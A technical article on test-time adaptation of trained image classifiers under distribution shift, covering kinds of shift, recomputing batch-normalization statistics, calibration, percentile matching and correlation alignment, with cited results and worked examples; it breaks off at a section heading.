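# Correcting a trained model at test time when the data have shifted

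## The problem and the general principle

Test-time adaptation is a family of machine-learning methods that change a trained model, or the processing around it, while the model is in use, using only the unlabelled data that arrive. Engineers use it when those data differ from the training data and accuracy falls. The training data come from the source distribution and the data in use come from the target distribution. A difference between the two is called a distribution shift. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024), a survey of more than 400 papers, dates the growth of this research to around 2020. The term "test-time alignment" fits many of these methods, but it also refers to steering language models towards human preferences, which is a different task.

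A neural classifier has two parts. The feature extractor turns an input $x$, such as the pixels of a photograph, into a list of numbers $z$, its features. The task head, often a single layer, turns $z$ into a probability for each class. Training fits the two parts together so that the head's class boundaries separate the features of source images. It does not constrain the head's output for feature values that source images never produced.

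Fog produces such values by lowering contrast and blurring edges. The features move, but the head still applies its old boundaries. In *ActMAD*, Mirza, Jané Soneira and colleagues (2022) measured the damage on an object detector, a network that locates and names the objects in a picture. They had trained it on KITTI, a set of street scenes recorded mostly in clear weather. The detector's mean average precision, which is 100 when it finds and names every object correctly, was 66.5 in simulated heavy rain and 19.6 in simulated fog with 30 metres of visibility. Their correction, which moves the network's internal values back towards those of clear weather, raised the fog score to 47.7 without any labels for the foggy images. Some of the remaining loss probably can't be corrected, because dense fog hides objects completely.

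A hospital that buys a new scanner has a similar problem. De Fauw et al. (2018) addressed it by designing a system for retinal scans with two networks. The first turns the raw scan into a tissue map that does not depend on the device, and the second uses the map to suggest a diagnosis, so only the first has to handle differences between scanners. Test-time adaptation attempts something like this separation in models that were trained without it.

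### Kinds of shift

The joint probability $p(x,y)$ of an input $x$ and its correct label $y$ factors in two ways. The first is $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, the probability of the input times the probability of the label given that input. The second is $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$, the probability of the label times the probability of the input given that label.

The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor moves and which stays put.

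Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, but not the distribution of correct labels for a given input, $p(y \mid x)$. Suppose 5% of a road camera's training images are foggy, and the model errs on 4% of clear images and 50% of foggy ones. Its overall error is 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 50% = 6.3%. If the camera is moved to a valley where 60% of the images are foggy, the error rises to 0.4 × 4% + 0.6 × 50% = 31.6%, even though the correct label for any given image is the same.

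Label shift changes the class frequencies $p(y)$ but not the appearance of each class, $p(x \mid y)$. Suppose a shadow appears on 80% of scans from sick patients and 10% of scans from healthy ones. In a clinic where 10% of patients are sick, the probability of disease given a shadow is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%, so "healthy" is the better guess. In a clinic where half the patients are sick, that probability is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or 89%. The share of scans with a shadow also rises, from 17% to 45%. The feature distribution therefore changes, although the feature extractor works as well as before and needs no repair.

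Concept shift changes $p(y \mid x)$ but not $p(x)$. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra et al., 2026) gives the example of a road surface whose visible features meant "safe" in dry weather but mean "unsafe" when the road is wet. If 90% of such stretches were safe in the source data and 30% are safe now, the error of a model that always predicts "safe" rises from 10% to 70%. The input distribution is the same as before, so no amount of unlabelled data can reveal the change. This is the simplest of several impossibility results for adaptation without labels.

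Surveys usually add conditional shift, in which $p(y)$ stays fixed and $p(x \mid y)$ changes. Maharana and colleagues give the example of a class "car" that consists mostly of sedans in training and mostly of trucks at test time. The categories overlap. For example, fog that affects every class equally and leaves the objects recognizable fits the definitions of both covariate and conditional shift.

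Xiao and Snoek find that the large majority of methods address covariate shift. In real deployments, covariate shift often occurs together with label shift, and an operator with only unlabelled data cannot easily tell how much of each is present. All these definitions also assume that the set of classes has not changed, so an object of a new class is a separate problem.

### The general objective

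Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, write the common principle as an optimization:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathcal{D}\big(q_T^{(\phi)}(z)\,\|\,q_S(z)\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(\phi)$$

Here $\phi$ is whatever part of the system the method may adjust, $q_T^{(\phi)}(z)$ is the distribution of features that the adjusted network produces from target inputs, and $q_S(z)$ is the distribution of features from source inputs. The divergence $\mathcal{D}$ measures how much the two distributions differ. Common choices are the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and optimal transport, which measures how far the points of one distribution must move to match the other. The penalty $\mathcal{R}$ grows as the system departs from the original model, and the weight $\lambda$ sets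 the strength of this penalty.

An example with one feature shows the trade-off. Suppose the feature averages 0 on source images and 2 in fog, and the only possible adjustment is to add a constant $b$. With the squared difference of means as the divergence and $b^2$ as the penalty, the method minimizes $(2+b)^2 + \lambda b^2$, which gives $b = -2/(1+\lambda)$. The correction removes the whole gap at $\lambda = 0$ and half of it at $\lambda = 1$. As $\lambda$ grows, the result approaches the frozen model, meaning the trained model with its weights unchanged. An operator who estimates the fog average from a few dozen images has good reason to stop short of the full correction, because the estimate is noisy.

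The divergence term is meant to help because the head has not changed, so its old boundaries should work again if the features return to their old distribution. But the term compares whole distributions and does not track where each image's features end up. If two equally common classes have features that form clouds of the same shape, an adjustment that moved each class to the other's cloud would bring the divergence to zero and make every prediction wrong. The penalty makes such a swap less likely, since it usually lies far from the original model, but does not rule it out.

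In practice nobody has the full distributions, so methods compare summaries of them. Mirza and colleagues use means and variances from several layers, which they compute on source data and store beforehand. They include no explicit penalty, but report that their detector regained its original accuracy once the simulated weather cleared.

The principle has another form, which works on predictions and needs no source statistics. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, adjust the model so as to lower the entropy of its predicted class probabilities:

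$$H(\hat{y}) = -\sum_c p(\hat{y}_c)\,\log p(\hat{y}_c)$$

Entropy is high when the probabilities spread over many classes and zero when one class has all of them. With natural logarithms, a 50/50 prediction between two classes has entropy 0.69 and a 90/10 prediction has 0.33. The reason for trusting this signal is empirical, since Wang and colleagues found that on corrupted images, predictions with lower entropy were more often right and entropy rose with the strength of the corruption. For a single image, entropy can be minimized trivially by giving all probability to whichever class already leads. Tent therefore minimizes entropy over a batch of images that share the adjusted parameters.

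Other methods in this group treat the model's own predictions as labels, or adjust the model to give the same answer on several altered copies of an image. All of them depend on the model's initial predictions being mostly right. Feature matching avoids that dependence but requires stored information from the source data. It also suits tasks such as object detection, where the output includes box coordinates, to which entropy does not directly apply.

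### What may change, and what the method may use

Many networks contain batch normalization layers, which subtract a stored mean from each channel's activations and divide by a stored standard deviation. The lightest intervention is to recompute these two statistics on target data. Other methods update the network's parameters. Tent changes only the scale and shift that follow each normalization, less than 1% of the parameters, whereas ActMAD updates all of them. Some methods leave the network frozen and alter the input, for instance by using a generative model to make a corrupted image look more like a source image. In transformer models, a method can tune a prompt, which is a small set of extra input vectors. Methods can also correct the output by rescaling the predicted probabilities or replacing the head.

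These choices differ a good deal in how much memory they need. Updating weights by gradient requires keeping the network's intermediate values in memory. Niu and colleagues cite 5,165 MB for Tent on ViT-Base, a vision transformer, and 832 MB for prediction alone. They advise making the smallest update that can capture the expected shift, because a wrong update to many weights does wider damage.

Methods also differ in what source information they can use. Some keep the labelled source data available at test time. Others keep only a summary, such as means and variances, and source-free methods keep only the model. Wang and colleagues point out that a developer may release a model without its data for reasons of bandwidth, privacy or profit, and that reprocessing the data at test time may take too much computation. Source-free methods are the easiest to deploy, but they have no fixed reference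 to keep the model from drifting.

Methods also differ in how much target data they have at once. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) distinguishes adaptation to a whole target set before any prediction, adaptation to each batch or single image on its own, and online adaptation, where batches arrive in a stream and each is seen only once. Usage is not settled, and Xiao and Snoek reserve the term test-time adaptation for changes made alongside prediction and treat the whole-set case as a neighbouring field.

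How long a change lasts is a separate choice. A typical gradient update at step $t$ is

$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^{t} - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}(x_t;\theta^{t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\alpha$ for the step size and $\mathcal{L}$ for a loss that needs no labels. Continual adaptation starts from the source weights once and carries every update forward. Episodic adaptation returns to the source weights after each input or batch, so a bad update does no lasting harm and a good one brings no lasting benefit. A method can learn from one image and keep the result for the whole stream, or learn from a large batch and then discard everything.

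### How this differs from retraining

The table follows a comparison by Wang and colleagues. Test-time training, in the third row, is a hybrid method in which developers add an auxiliary task to the original training, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated, and keep training the model on that task during use.

| Setting | Source data needed | Target data needed | When the model learns from target data |
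|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | none | inputs and labels | before use |
| Domain adaptation | inputs and labels | inputs | before use |
| Test-time training | inputs and labels, in the original training only | inputs | during use |
| Fully test-time adaptation | none | inputs | during use |

Fine-tuning, the usual form of retraining, requires labeled target data. Domain adaptation needs no target labels, but it requires the source and target data together in advance, and the resulting model stays fixed. If fog appears after that, the model cannot adapt to it.

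Adapting a model without its source data can be less accurate than adapting with it. Wang and colleagues took a classifier trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and applied it to SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Without adaptation, its error was 71.3%. A domain adaptation method that trained on both sets together reduced the error to 38.7%, while Tent, which adapts without source data, raised it to 79.8%. In the opposite direction, from SVHN to MNIST, Tent cut the error from 18.2% to 8.2%, but the best domain adaptation method they cite reached 0.6%. These results suggest that adapting before deployment is better when an operator still has the source data and can collect target data beforehand.

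### ImageNet-C, CIFAR-10-C and mean corruption error

Most of the field's results come from two benchmarks introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). One of them, ImageNet-C, applies 15 artificial corruptions, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 versions of the set. Researchers may not train a model on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to test it on damage it was not prepared for.

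Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so a plain average would let the hard corruptions dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet, an early deep network. If $E_{s,c}^{f}$ is the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^{f} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}$$

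and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage. Lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by construction. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, scores 76.7 overall and 66 on fog, which means that its errors in fog add up to 66% of AlexNet's. A score can exceed 100, and the small network SqueezeNet has 104.4.

Papers report both mCE and error rate, which are different measures. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, has an mCE of 84.7. Mirza and colleagues measured its actual error at 48.5% at the mildest severity and 86.2% at the worst, with an average of about 68%. Many adaptation papers report only the error at the worst severity. A low mCE can also reflect a classifier that is better in general. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the increase in error from clean to corrupted images, they found almost no progress from AlexNet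 to ResNet.

CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which are small pictures in ten classes. Results on it depend heavily on the starting model. At the worst severity, the unadapted network in the Tent experiments had an error of 40.8%, while the one in the ActMAD experiments, whose training had included mixtures of altered images, had 18.3%. A ten-point gain would remove about a quarter of the first network's errors and more than half of the second's.

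The usual protocol for continual adaptation presents the corruptions one after another without resetting the model, using 10,000 images per corruption for CIFAR-10-C and 5,000 for ImageNet-C. The benchmarks corrupt a fixed set of images without changing the class frequencies, and Wang and colleagues also shuffled the images so that each batch contained a mixture of classes. This setup tests covariate shift under favourable conditions, so a method can score well and still fail on video from a camera that films the same empty road for an hour.

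## Recomputing normalization statistics on the test data

By the early 1990s, speech recognition engineers were doing something very similar to recomputing the stored statistics of batch normalization layers, and they ran into two problems that later appeared in image classifiers.

### Cepstral mean normalization

A speech recognizer cuts a recording into short frames and computes a cepstrum for each one, which is a list of numbers derived from the logarithm of the frame's frequency spectrum. A microphone or telephone line amplifies some frequencies more than others, so it multiplies the spectrum by a fixed set of factors. The logarithm turns this multiplication into an addition. If $s_t$ is the cepstrum of the speech in frame $t$ and $c$ is the contribution of the microphone, the recognizer receives $y_t = c + s_t$. Cepstral mean normalization subtracts the average over the recording:

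$$y_t - \bar{y} = (c + s_t) - (c + \bar{s}) = s_t - \bar{s}$$

The microphone's contribution cancels, whatever it was.

In 1993 Liu, Stern and colleagues, in *Efficient Cepstral Normalization for Robust Speech Recognition*, tested mean normalization on newspaper sentences dictated into unfamiliar desktop microphones, telephone handsets and speakerphones. It reduced errors almost as much as their own far more elaborate method, which needed paired recordings from many environments, and it did not hurt performance on the original microphone. The error rate on the unfamiliar microphones was 21.4% with mean normalization alone and 16.2% with both methods together. They had expected a gap, because background noise adds to the sound instead of multiplying its spectrum. Its effect on the cepstrum therefore varies from frame to frame, so subtracting one constant cannot remove it.

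The subtraction also removes $\bar{s}$, the average of the speech itself. Westphal points out in *The Use of Cepstral Means in Conversational Speech Recognition* that an utterance in a conversation may be a single word, in which case the average depends heavily on which word it is. On recorded telephone calls, averaging over everything a speaker said instead of over each utterance lowered the word error rate from 39.8% to 38.3%.

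The mean also depends on how much of a recording is silence. Suppose that with a given microphone one cepstral number averages 5 in speech and 1 in silence. A recording that is 80% speech has a mean of 4.2, and one that is 40% speech has a mean of 2.6, so the recognizer subtracts different amounts although the microphone is the same. Westphal therefore averaged over speech frames only. With a microphone on a table between two speakers, this lowered the word error rate from 49.2% to 42.5%. It gave no improvement on headset recordings that matched the training data.

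### Batch normalization in training and in use

Image networks acquired a similar operation in 2015, when Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalization to speed up training. For an activation $x$ in a given channel, the layer computes

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad y = \gamma\hat{x} + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the channel, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a scale and a shift that the network learns. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ come from the current batch, averaged over all its images and all positions within each image. The layer also keeps a running average of both. When training ends, the running averages become fixed, and the network uses them for every later prediction. An image then gets the same prediction whichever other images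 arrive with it.

The stored values are wrong if the target data have different statistics. For example, a channel might have a stored mean of 0 and a stored variance of 1, but its activations on foggy images might have a mean of 2 and a variance of 4. Normalizing with the stored values leaves the activations unchanged, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The next layer was trained on inputs with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so it produces outputs unlike those it produced in training, and the mismatch continues through the network.

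Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*, looked for this mismatch directly. They fed a trained network batches of 64 images from two sources covering the same classes, the Caltech-256 photograph collection and Bing image search. They recorded the channel means and variances at one layer for each batch. A linear classifier using only these statistics could identify each batch's source almost perfectly. Batches from the two sources formed separate clusters in both shallow and deep layers, which suggests that correcting the output layer alone is not enough.

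A later experiment supports this. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, recomputed the statistics of only the last normalization layer on CIFAR-10-C and kept the stored values in the others. The network did noticeably worse than with no correction.

### AdaBN

Li and colleagues proposed that a network's weights hold what it has learned about the labels, while its normalization statistics hold what is specific to the data source. Their method, Adaptive Batch Normalization (AdaBN), therefore runs the target images through the network, computes the mean and variance of every neuron, and replaces the stored values with these. It leaves $\gamma$, $\beta$ and the weights unchanged, and there is nothing to tune.

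The proposal can only be approximately true, because a channel's mean also depends on what the images show. A channel that responds to wheels will have a higher mean on a set of images with many cars, whatever the weather, much as a recording with few pauses has a different cepstral mean from one with many.

The gains varied widely. On Office-31, a set of product and office photographs from three sources, AdaBN raised average accuracy over six transfers from 75.5% to 76.7%. Accuracy rose most in the transfer from Amazon product pictures to webcam images, from 70.3% to 74.2%, but fell slightly in the reverse transfer, from 57.9% to 57.4%. A harder test was finding clouds in images from satellites other than the one that supplied the training data. Mean intersection over union, the overlap between predicted and true cloud areas divided by their combined area, rose from 39.0% to 64.5% on one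 satellite and from 14.5% to 29.7% on another. A large gain makes sense here because different sensors give images different colours and value ranges, much like a change of microphone in speech.

AdaBN corrects each channel separately and ignores correlations between channels. Li and colleagues explain that correcting the correlations would require inverting a covariance matrix, which usually cannot be inverted because a batch contains fewer images than the layer has features.

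Other researchers applied the idea during training. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) describes AutoDIAL, which adds separate alignment layers for source and target inputs and lets the target data influence the weights. *Normalization Techniques in Training DNNs* (2020) covers networks with a separate branch of normalization layers for each data source, as well as DSON, which averages batch statistics with those of single images. AdaBN needs none of this preparation and works on a model that somebody else has trained.

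### Blending source and target statistics

AdaBN in its basic form uses the whole target set, which an operator seldom has when the first predictions are due. A small batch gives noisy estimates. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, therefore kept the source statistics as a starting point and moved away from them as target images accumulated:

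$$w = \frac{N}{N+n}, \qquad \bar{\mu} = w\,\mu_s + (1-w)\,\hat{\mu}_t, \qquad \bar{\sigma}^2 = w\,\sigma_s^2 + (1-w)\,\hat{\sigma}_t^2$$

Here $w$ is the weight on the source values, $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s^2$ are the stored source values, and $\hat{\mu}_t$ and $\hat{\sigma}_t^2$ are the values measured on $n$ target images. The source values count as if they came from $N$ additional images. Setting $N = 0$ uses only the target values, and a very large $N$ effectively restores the frozen model.

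In the fog example, the source has mean 0 and variance 1, and the target has mean 2 and variance 4. With $N = 16$ and $n = 8$, the source gets a weight of two thirds, so the blended mean is 0.67 and the blended variance is (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 4 = 2. An activation of 2, the average for a foggy image, becomes (2 − 0.67)/√2 = 0.94. The frozen model would leave it at 2, and full replacement would make it 0. The blended variance is smaller than the variance of 16 source and 8 target values pooled together, 2.89, because the formula leaves out the distance between the two means.

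Schneider and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet-C. They split the 50,000 images of each corruption and severity into batches of $n$, and used each whole batch to recompute the statistics before classifying its images. They chose $N$ on four extra corruptions that do not count towards the score. With all 50,000 images in one batch and no weight on the source statistics, the mCE of ResNet-50 fell from 76.7 to 62.2, and its average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. The table gives the mCE for some smaller batches.

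| Images in the batch ($n$) | $N = 1$ | $N = 16$ | $N = 64$ | $N = 128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 75.4 |
| 8 | 71.6 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 69.4 |
| 32 | 64.5 | 63.4 | 62.2 | 63.2 |
| 128 | 62.8 | 62.5 | 62.0 | 61.6 |

Even a single image helps if the estimate also uses the source statistics, because a convolutional layer averages over many positions in each image. Without enough weight on those statistics, a single image works very poorly, and the mCE of 117.8 at $N = 1$ is worse than AlexNet's. If the source statistics get no weight, the method needs about 8 images to match the frozen model. With 32 images, it achieves most of the gain for any sensible $N$.

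A simple model explains the trade-off. If activations are independent draws from a normal distribution with true mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$, the expected squared error of the blended mean is

$$w^2\,(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2 + (1-w)^2\,\frac{\sigma_t^2}{n}$$

The first term is the error from using the source statistics, and the second is the noise in the target estimate. Setting the derivative with respect to $N$ to zero gives the best value, $N = \sigma_t^2/(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2$. In the fog example this is 4/4 = 1, so $N = 16$ is much too large for that shift. It would suit a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation. The best $N$ does not depend on the batch size in this model, but it grows with batch size in the table. The model is rough in at least one respect, since it treats neighbouring positions in an image as independent when they are far from it.

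The gain extended beyond ResNet-50 to every family among 25 standard ImageNet networks, often by around 10 points of mCE. Networks trained specifically to resist corruption improved too. The mCE of a ResNet-50 trained with two kinds of heavy image alteration, DeepAugment and AugMix, fell from 53.6 to 45.4, the best result for that architecture in 2020.

None of these experiments changed the networks' weights. Since changing the means and variances recovered so much accuracy, the features the networks rely on must still have been present in the corrupted images, but with the wrong offset and scale.

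Schneider and colleagues report that keeping a running average of the statistics over successive batches comes close to using the full dataset, even when images arrive one at a time. They also tell users to shuffle the test images so that the statistics reflect a normal mix of classes, but someone running a live camera can't do that.

### Calibration and natural shifts

Nado and colleagues developed nearly the same method at the same time. They used the statistics of the current batch alone, with no source values, and reached an mCE of 60.28 with ResNet-50. Their main interest was calibration, meaning whether a model's stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. They measured it by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and computing the expected calibration error:

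$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_i \frac{|B_i|}{M}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_i)-\mathrm{conf}(B_i)\big|$$

where $B_i$ is the set of predictions in bin $i$, $M$ is the total number of predictions, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in the bin. If a model is 90% confident in every prediction and right in 70% of them, its ECE is 0.20.

Networks tend to stay confident on shifted data while their accuracy falls. Recomputing the statistics improved calibration on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, and batches of 100 were enough for most of the benefit. It also slowed the loss of calibration on corrupted advertising-click records, so the effect is not confined to images. Nado and colleagues then reused the statistics from the first batch of each corruption for all later batches, with only slightly worse results. An operator can therefore collect statistics once and return to predictions that do not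 depend on the rest of the batch, which also limits what an attacker can do by adding images to the batch.

On photographs that differ from the training set in more natural ways, the results were mixed. ImageNet-V2 is a newer test set collected by the same procedure as ImageNet. Recomputing the statistics lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on it from 62.0% to 58.3%, because there was no systematic shift to remove and the new estimates were noisier than the good ones already stored. ResNet-50's ECE improved from 0.085 to 0.065, but the ECE of a ten-network ensemble worsened from 0.020 to 0.026.

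ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs selected because a standard network misclassifies them. Recomputing the statistics on these images lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of another network, DenseNet-121, from 0.41 to 0.29, but its accuracy only rose from 1.80% to 1.87%. The network still misclassified almost every image, though with less confidence. Recomputing the statistics therefore did not repair the features, but the lower confidence has some value if a person reviews uncertain cases.

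Schneider and colleagues also found that the gain varied between datasets. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes, recomputing the statistics lowered ResNet-50's error from 63.8% to 59.9%. On ObjectNet, where photographers deliberately varied viewpoints and backgrounds, the error fell only from 78.2% to 76.0%. They suspected that the method works only when the images in a batch share the same shift, and tested this by shuffling all the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C together. Recomputing the statistics then lowered the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%.

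Nado and colleagues still saw better calibration with up to 19 corruptions mixed together, so one of the two properties can improve without the other. Burns and Steinhardt later found more cases where this kind of matching fails.

### Networks pretrained on very large datasets

An important early warning was that recomputing the statistics did not help some networks trained on far more data. Schneider and colleagues compared versions of ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50. The version trained on ImageNet alone improved from 66.6 to 56.7 mCE. The same architecture, pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, barely changed, going from 51.7 to 51.6. A still larger version with the same pretraining got worse, going from 45.7 to 47.3.

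Nado and colleagues saw the same reversal with Noisy Student, a network pretrained on 300 million images. They suggest that such a large collection already contains many images that look like the corrupted ones, which would make the stored statistics better than any computed from a small batch.

Strong networks can also gain from recomputation. The ResNeXt-101 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix started at an mCE of 44.5, slightly better than the largest Instagram network, and improved to 38.0. Variety in the pretraining data therefore looks like a better explanation than network quality for why some networks gain less, though probably not a complete one. In SimCLRv2, a family of networks pretrained without labels, recomputation helped ResNet-50 (72.4 to 68.0) and slightly hurt the deeper ResNet-152 (63.7 to 64.2).

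The 2020 scores were among the best of their time, but they came mostly from convolutional networks trained on about 1.2 million images. A developer who starts from a model with very broad pretraining therefore has less reason to expect a gain of 10 points, and some reason to check for a loss.

### Why group and layer normalization leave nothing to swap

Many newer networks use group or layer normalization instead of batch normalization. Group normalization divides a layer's channels into groups and computes a mean and variance for each group within a single image. Layer normalization, the usual choice in transformers, computes them over all the features of one input. A vision transformer does this separately for each token, the vector that represents one patch of the image. As Kim, Han and Hwang (2026) note in *AcTTA*, layer normalization does not depend on running statistics from the source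 data. It uses the current input in both training and deployment, so there are no stored values to replace.

Group normalization does not protect a network from shift. If fog raises one channel by 2 and lowers another in the same group by 2, the group's mean is unchanged, so subtracting it corrects neither channel. Schneider and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with group normalization and measured an mCE of 72.4. This was better than the 76.7 of the unadapted batch-normalized network but much worse than the 62.2 that network reached after its statistics were recomputed. They interpret this to mean that the shift is still present inside group-normalized networks but can no longer be corrected by replacing two numbers per channel. On ObjectNet, where batches share no common shift, the group-normalized network had the lower error of the two, at 70.8%.

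### Matching percentiles

*Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration* (Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues, 2025; WACV 2026 computer vision conference) extends the approach to networks of this kind. Its method, AQR, works on the outputs of any type of normalization layer and matches the whole distribution of each channel instead of its mean and variance.

Before deployment, AQR passes 10,000 training images through the network and stores 101 percentiles for every channel, from the 0th to the 100th. During use it computes the same percentiles on each batch. If an activation $x$ lies between the $j$th and the next percentile of the batch, it moves to the corresponding place in the source distribution:

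$$\mathrm{AQR}(x) = p_j^S + \frac{x-p_j^T}{p_{j+1}^T-p_j^T}\,\big(p_{j+1}^S-p_j^S\big)$$

with $S$ for source and $T$ for target. Suppose the 40th and 41st percentiles are 1.0 and 1.4 in the batch and −0.2 and −0.1 in the source data. An activation of 1.1 is a quarter of the way along its interval, so it becomes −0.175.

Matching percentiles works better than matching means and variances when a corruption distorts activations unevenly. Suppose a channel takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often on clean images, and the corruption squares them to 0, 1, 4 and 9. Matching the mean and standard deviation turns these into 0.38, 0.70, 1.66 and 3.26. Matching percentiles restores 0, 1, 2 and 3 because squaring preserves their order.

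Mehrbod and colleagues prove the general version for a network with one hidden layer. If each neuron's corrupted value is a strictly increasing function of its clean value, exact percentile matching recovers the clean value, while matching mean and variance does so only when that function is a straight line. Random noise breaks this condition because it can turn equal clean values into different corrupted ones. They also assume that, without the corruption, the target images would have had the same distribution as the source images. A batch with an unusual mix of classes violates this assumption, so AQR would force its activations into a distribution they should not have.

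The extreme percentiles need separate treatment. The smallest of 128 values is usually less extreme than the smallest of 10,000, so mapping one onto the other stretches the ends of the distribution. AQR draws 100 source values at a time, 1,000 times, and stores the average minimum and maximum. With batches of 128 on ImageNet-C, this raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 30.8% to 33.7%. A cruder fix, which replaced everything beyond the batch's 1st and 99th percentiles with those two values, lowered accuracy to 3.4%. Using 11 percentiles instead of 101 lowered accuracy at the worst severity from 34.2% to 29.8% with batches of 512.

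The table shows average accuracy (%) over 19 ImageNet-C corruptions at the worst severity, with batches of 512. The middle column shows results from recomputing batch statistics alone, which Mehrbod and colleagues call TTN (test-time normalization). Lim and colleagues use the same abbreviation for a different method from 2023.

| Network | Unadapted | Recomputed statistics | AQR |
|---|---|---|---|
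| ResNet-50, batch normalization | 19.4 | 32.9 | 34.2 |
| ResNet-50, group normalization | 32.6 | not applicable | 37.3 |
| ViT-Base, pretrained on a larger image set | 40.6 | not applicable | 45.9 |
| ViT-Base, trained on ImageNet only | 24.6 | not applicable | 28.9 |

For batch-normalized networks, using the shape of the distribution as well as its mean and variance adds only about 1.3 points here. AQR helps networks without batch normalization more, adding 4 to 5 points where they had no correction before.

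AQR also outperformed Tent, which minimizes the entropy of predictions, in all four rows, but the comparison favoured AQR. The experiments were episodic, with a reset after every batch, so Tent could take only one step before the reset erased its update. AQR carries nothing over between batches, so resets do not affect it and its errors cannot build up over a long stream.

AQR does not always give the best accuracy. On CIFAR-100-C at the highest severity, with batches of 128, its accuracy was 55.7%, compared with 56.4% for plain recomputation. In the group-normalized ResNet-50 at medium severity, it raised accuracy on glass blur from 21.2% to 36.9% but lowered it on Gaussian noise from 54.5% to 50.9%. The drop on Gaussian noise is consistent with the proof being weaker for random noise.

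The choice of layers can matter more than any of this. In the pretrained ViT-Base at medium severity, applying AQR to the top half of the transformer blocks gave 63.7% accuracy, compared with 60.0% for the frozen model and 36.3% when AQR was applied to all the blocks. Mehrbod and colleagues suspect the residual stream, which carries each block's input around the block and adds it back to the output, because normalization inside the block doesn't correct it. They found the better setting by measuring accuracy, which requires labelled images.

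## Matching activations to stored training statistics

Feature alignment changes a model's weights or activations until summaries of the target activations resemble those recorded on source data. Unlike recomputing normalization statistics, it can correct channels jointly and can be used in layers that don't store those statistics. Feature alignment methods differ mainly in how detailed the summaries are and whether they need gradient updates.

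### Correlations between features

Features can have the same means and variances on source and target data even when the relation between them has changed. Suppose one feature responds to edges and another to texture, and each has mean 0 and variance 1 on both source and target images. Their correlation is 0.6 on source images but −0.6 on target images. Normalizing each feature separately would not correct this mismatch.

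Correlation alignment, or CORAL, corrects it. Sun, Feng and Saenko introduced the method in *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (2015). In the form that suits test-time use, it computes

$$z' = (z-\mu_t)\,\Sigma_t^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_s^{1/2} + \mu_s$$

where $z$ is the row of features for one image, and $\mu_t$ and $\mu_s$ are the mean features of the target and source data. $\Sigma_t$ and $\Sigma_s$ are the covariance matrices, which contain the variance of every feature and the covariance of every pair. The factor $\Sigma_t^{-1/2}$ whitens the features, which means that it removes their correlations and sets every variance to 1. The factor $\Sigma_s^{1/2}$ then recolours them with the variances and correlations of the source data.

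In the example, target features have a variance of 0.4 along the diagonal (1, 1) and 1.6 along the diagonal (1, −1). In the source data, these variances are swapped. Whitening and recolouring therefore stretch the features by √(1.6/0.4) = 2 along (1, 1) and halve them along (1, −1). An image with features (1, 1) moves to (2, 2), and one with features (1, −1) moves to (0.5, −0.5). The correlation over all images becomes 0.6 again. Rotating the whitened features before recolouring them would give the same covariance, so matching the covariance does not guarantee that each class returns to its original position.

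Sun, Feng and Saenko originally whitened the source features, recoloured them with the target covariance and trained a new classifier on the result, which requires labelled source data. At test time the classifier is already trained, so the target features have to be transformed to match the source instead.

Li and colleagues did not correct correlations in AdaBN because a covariance matrix estimated from too few images cannot be inverted. A longer account, *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016), makes the matrix invertible by adding a small constant to its diagonal. The whole transformation then took less than a minute on a laptop for sets of 795 and 2,817 images, with 4,096 features per image. Small batches still give poor estimates of most correlations, because the constant does not supply the missing information.

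### ActMAD

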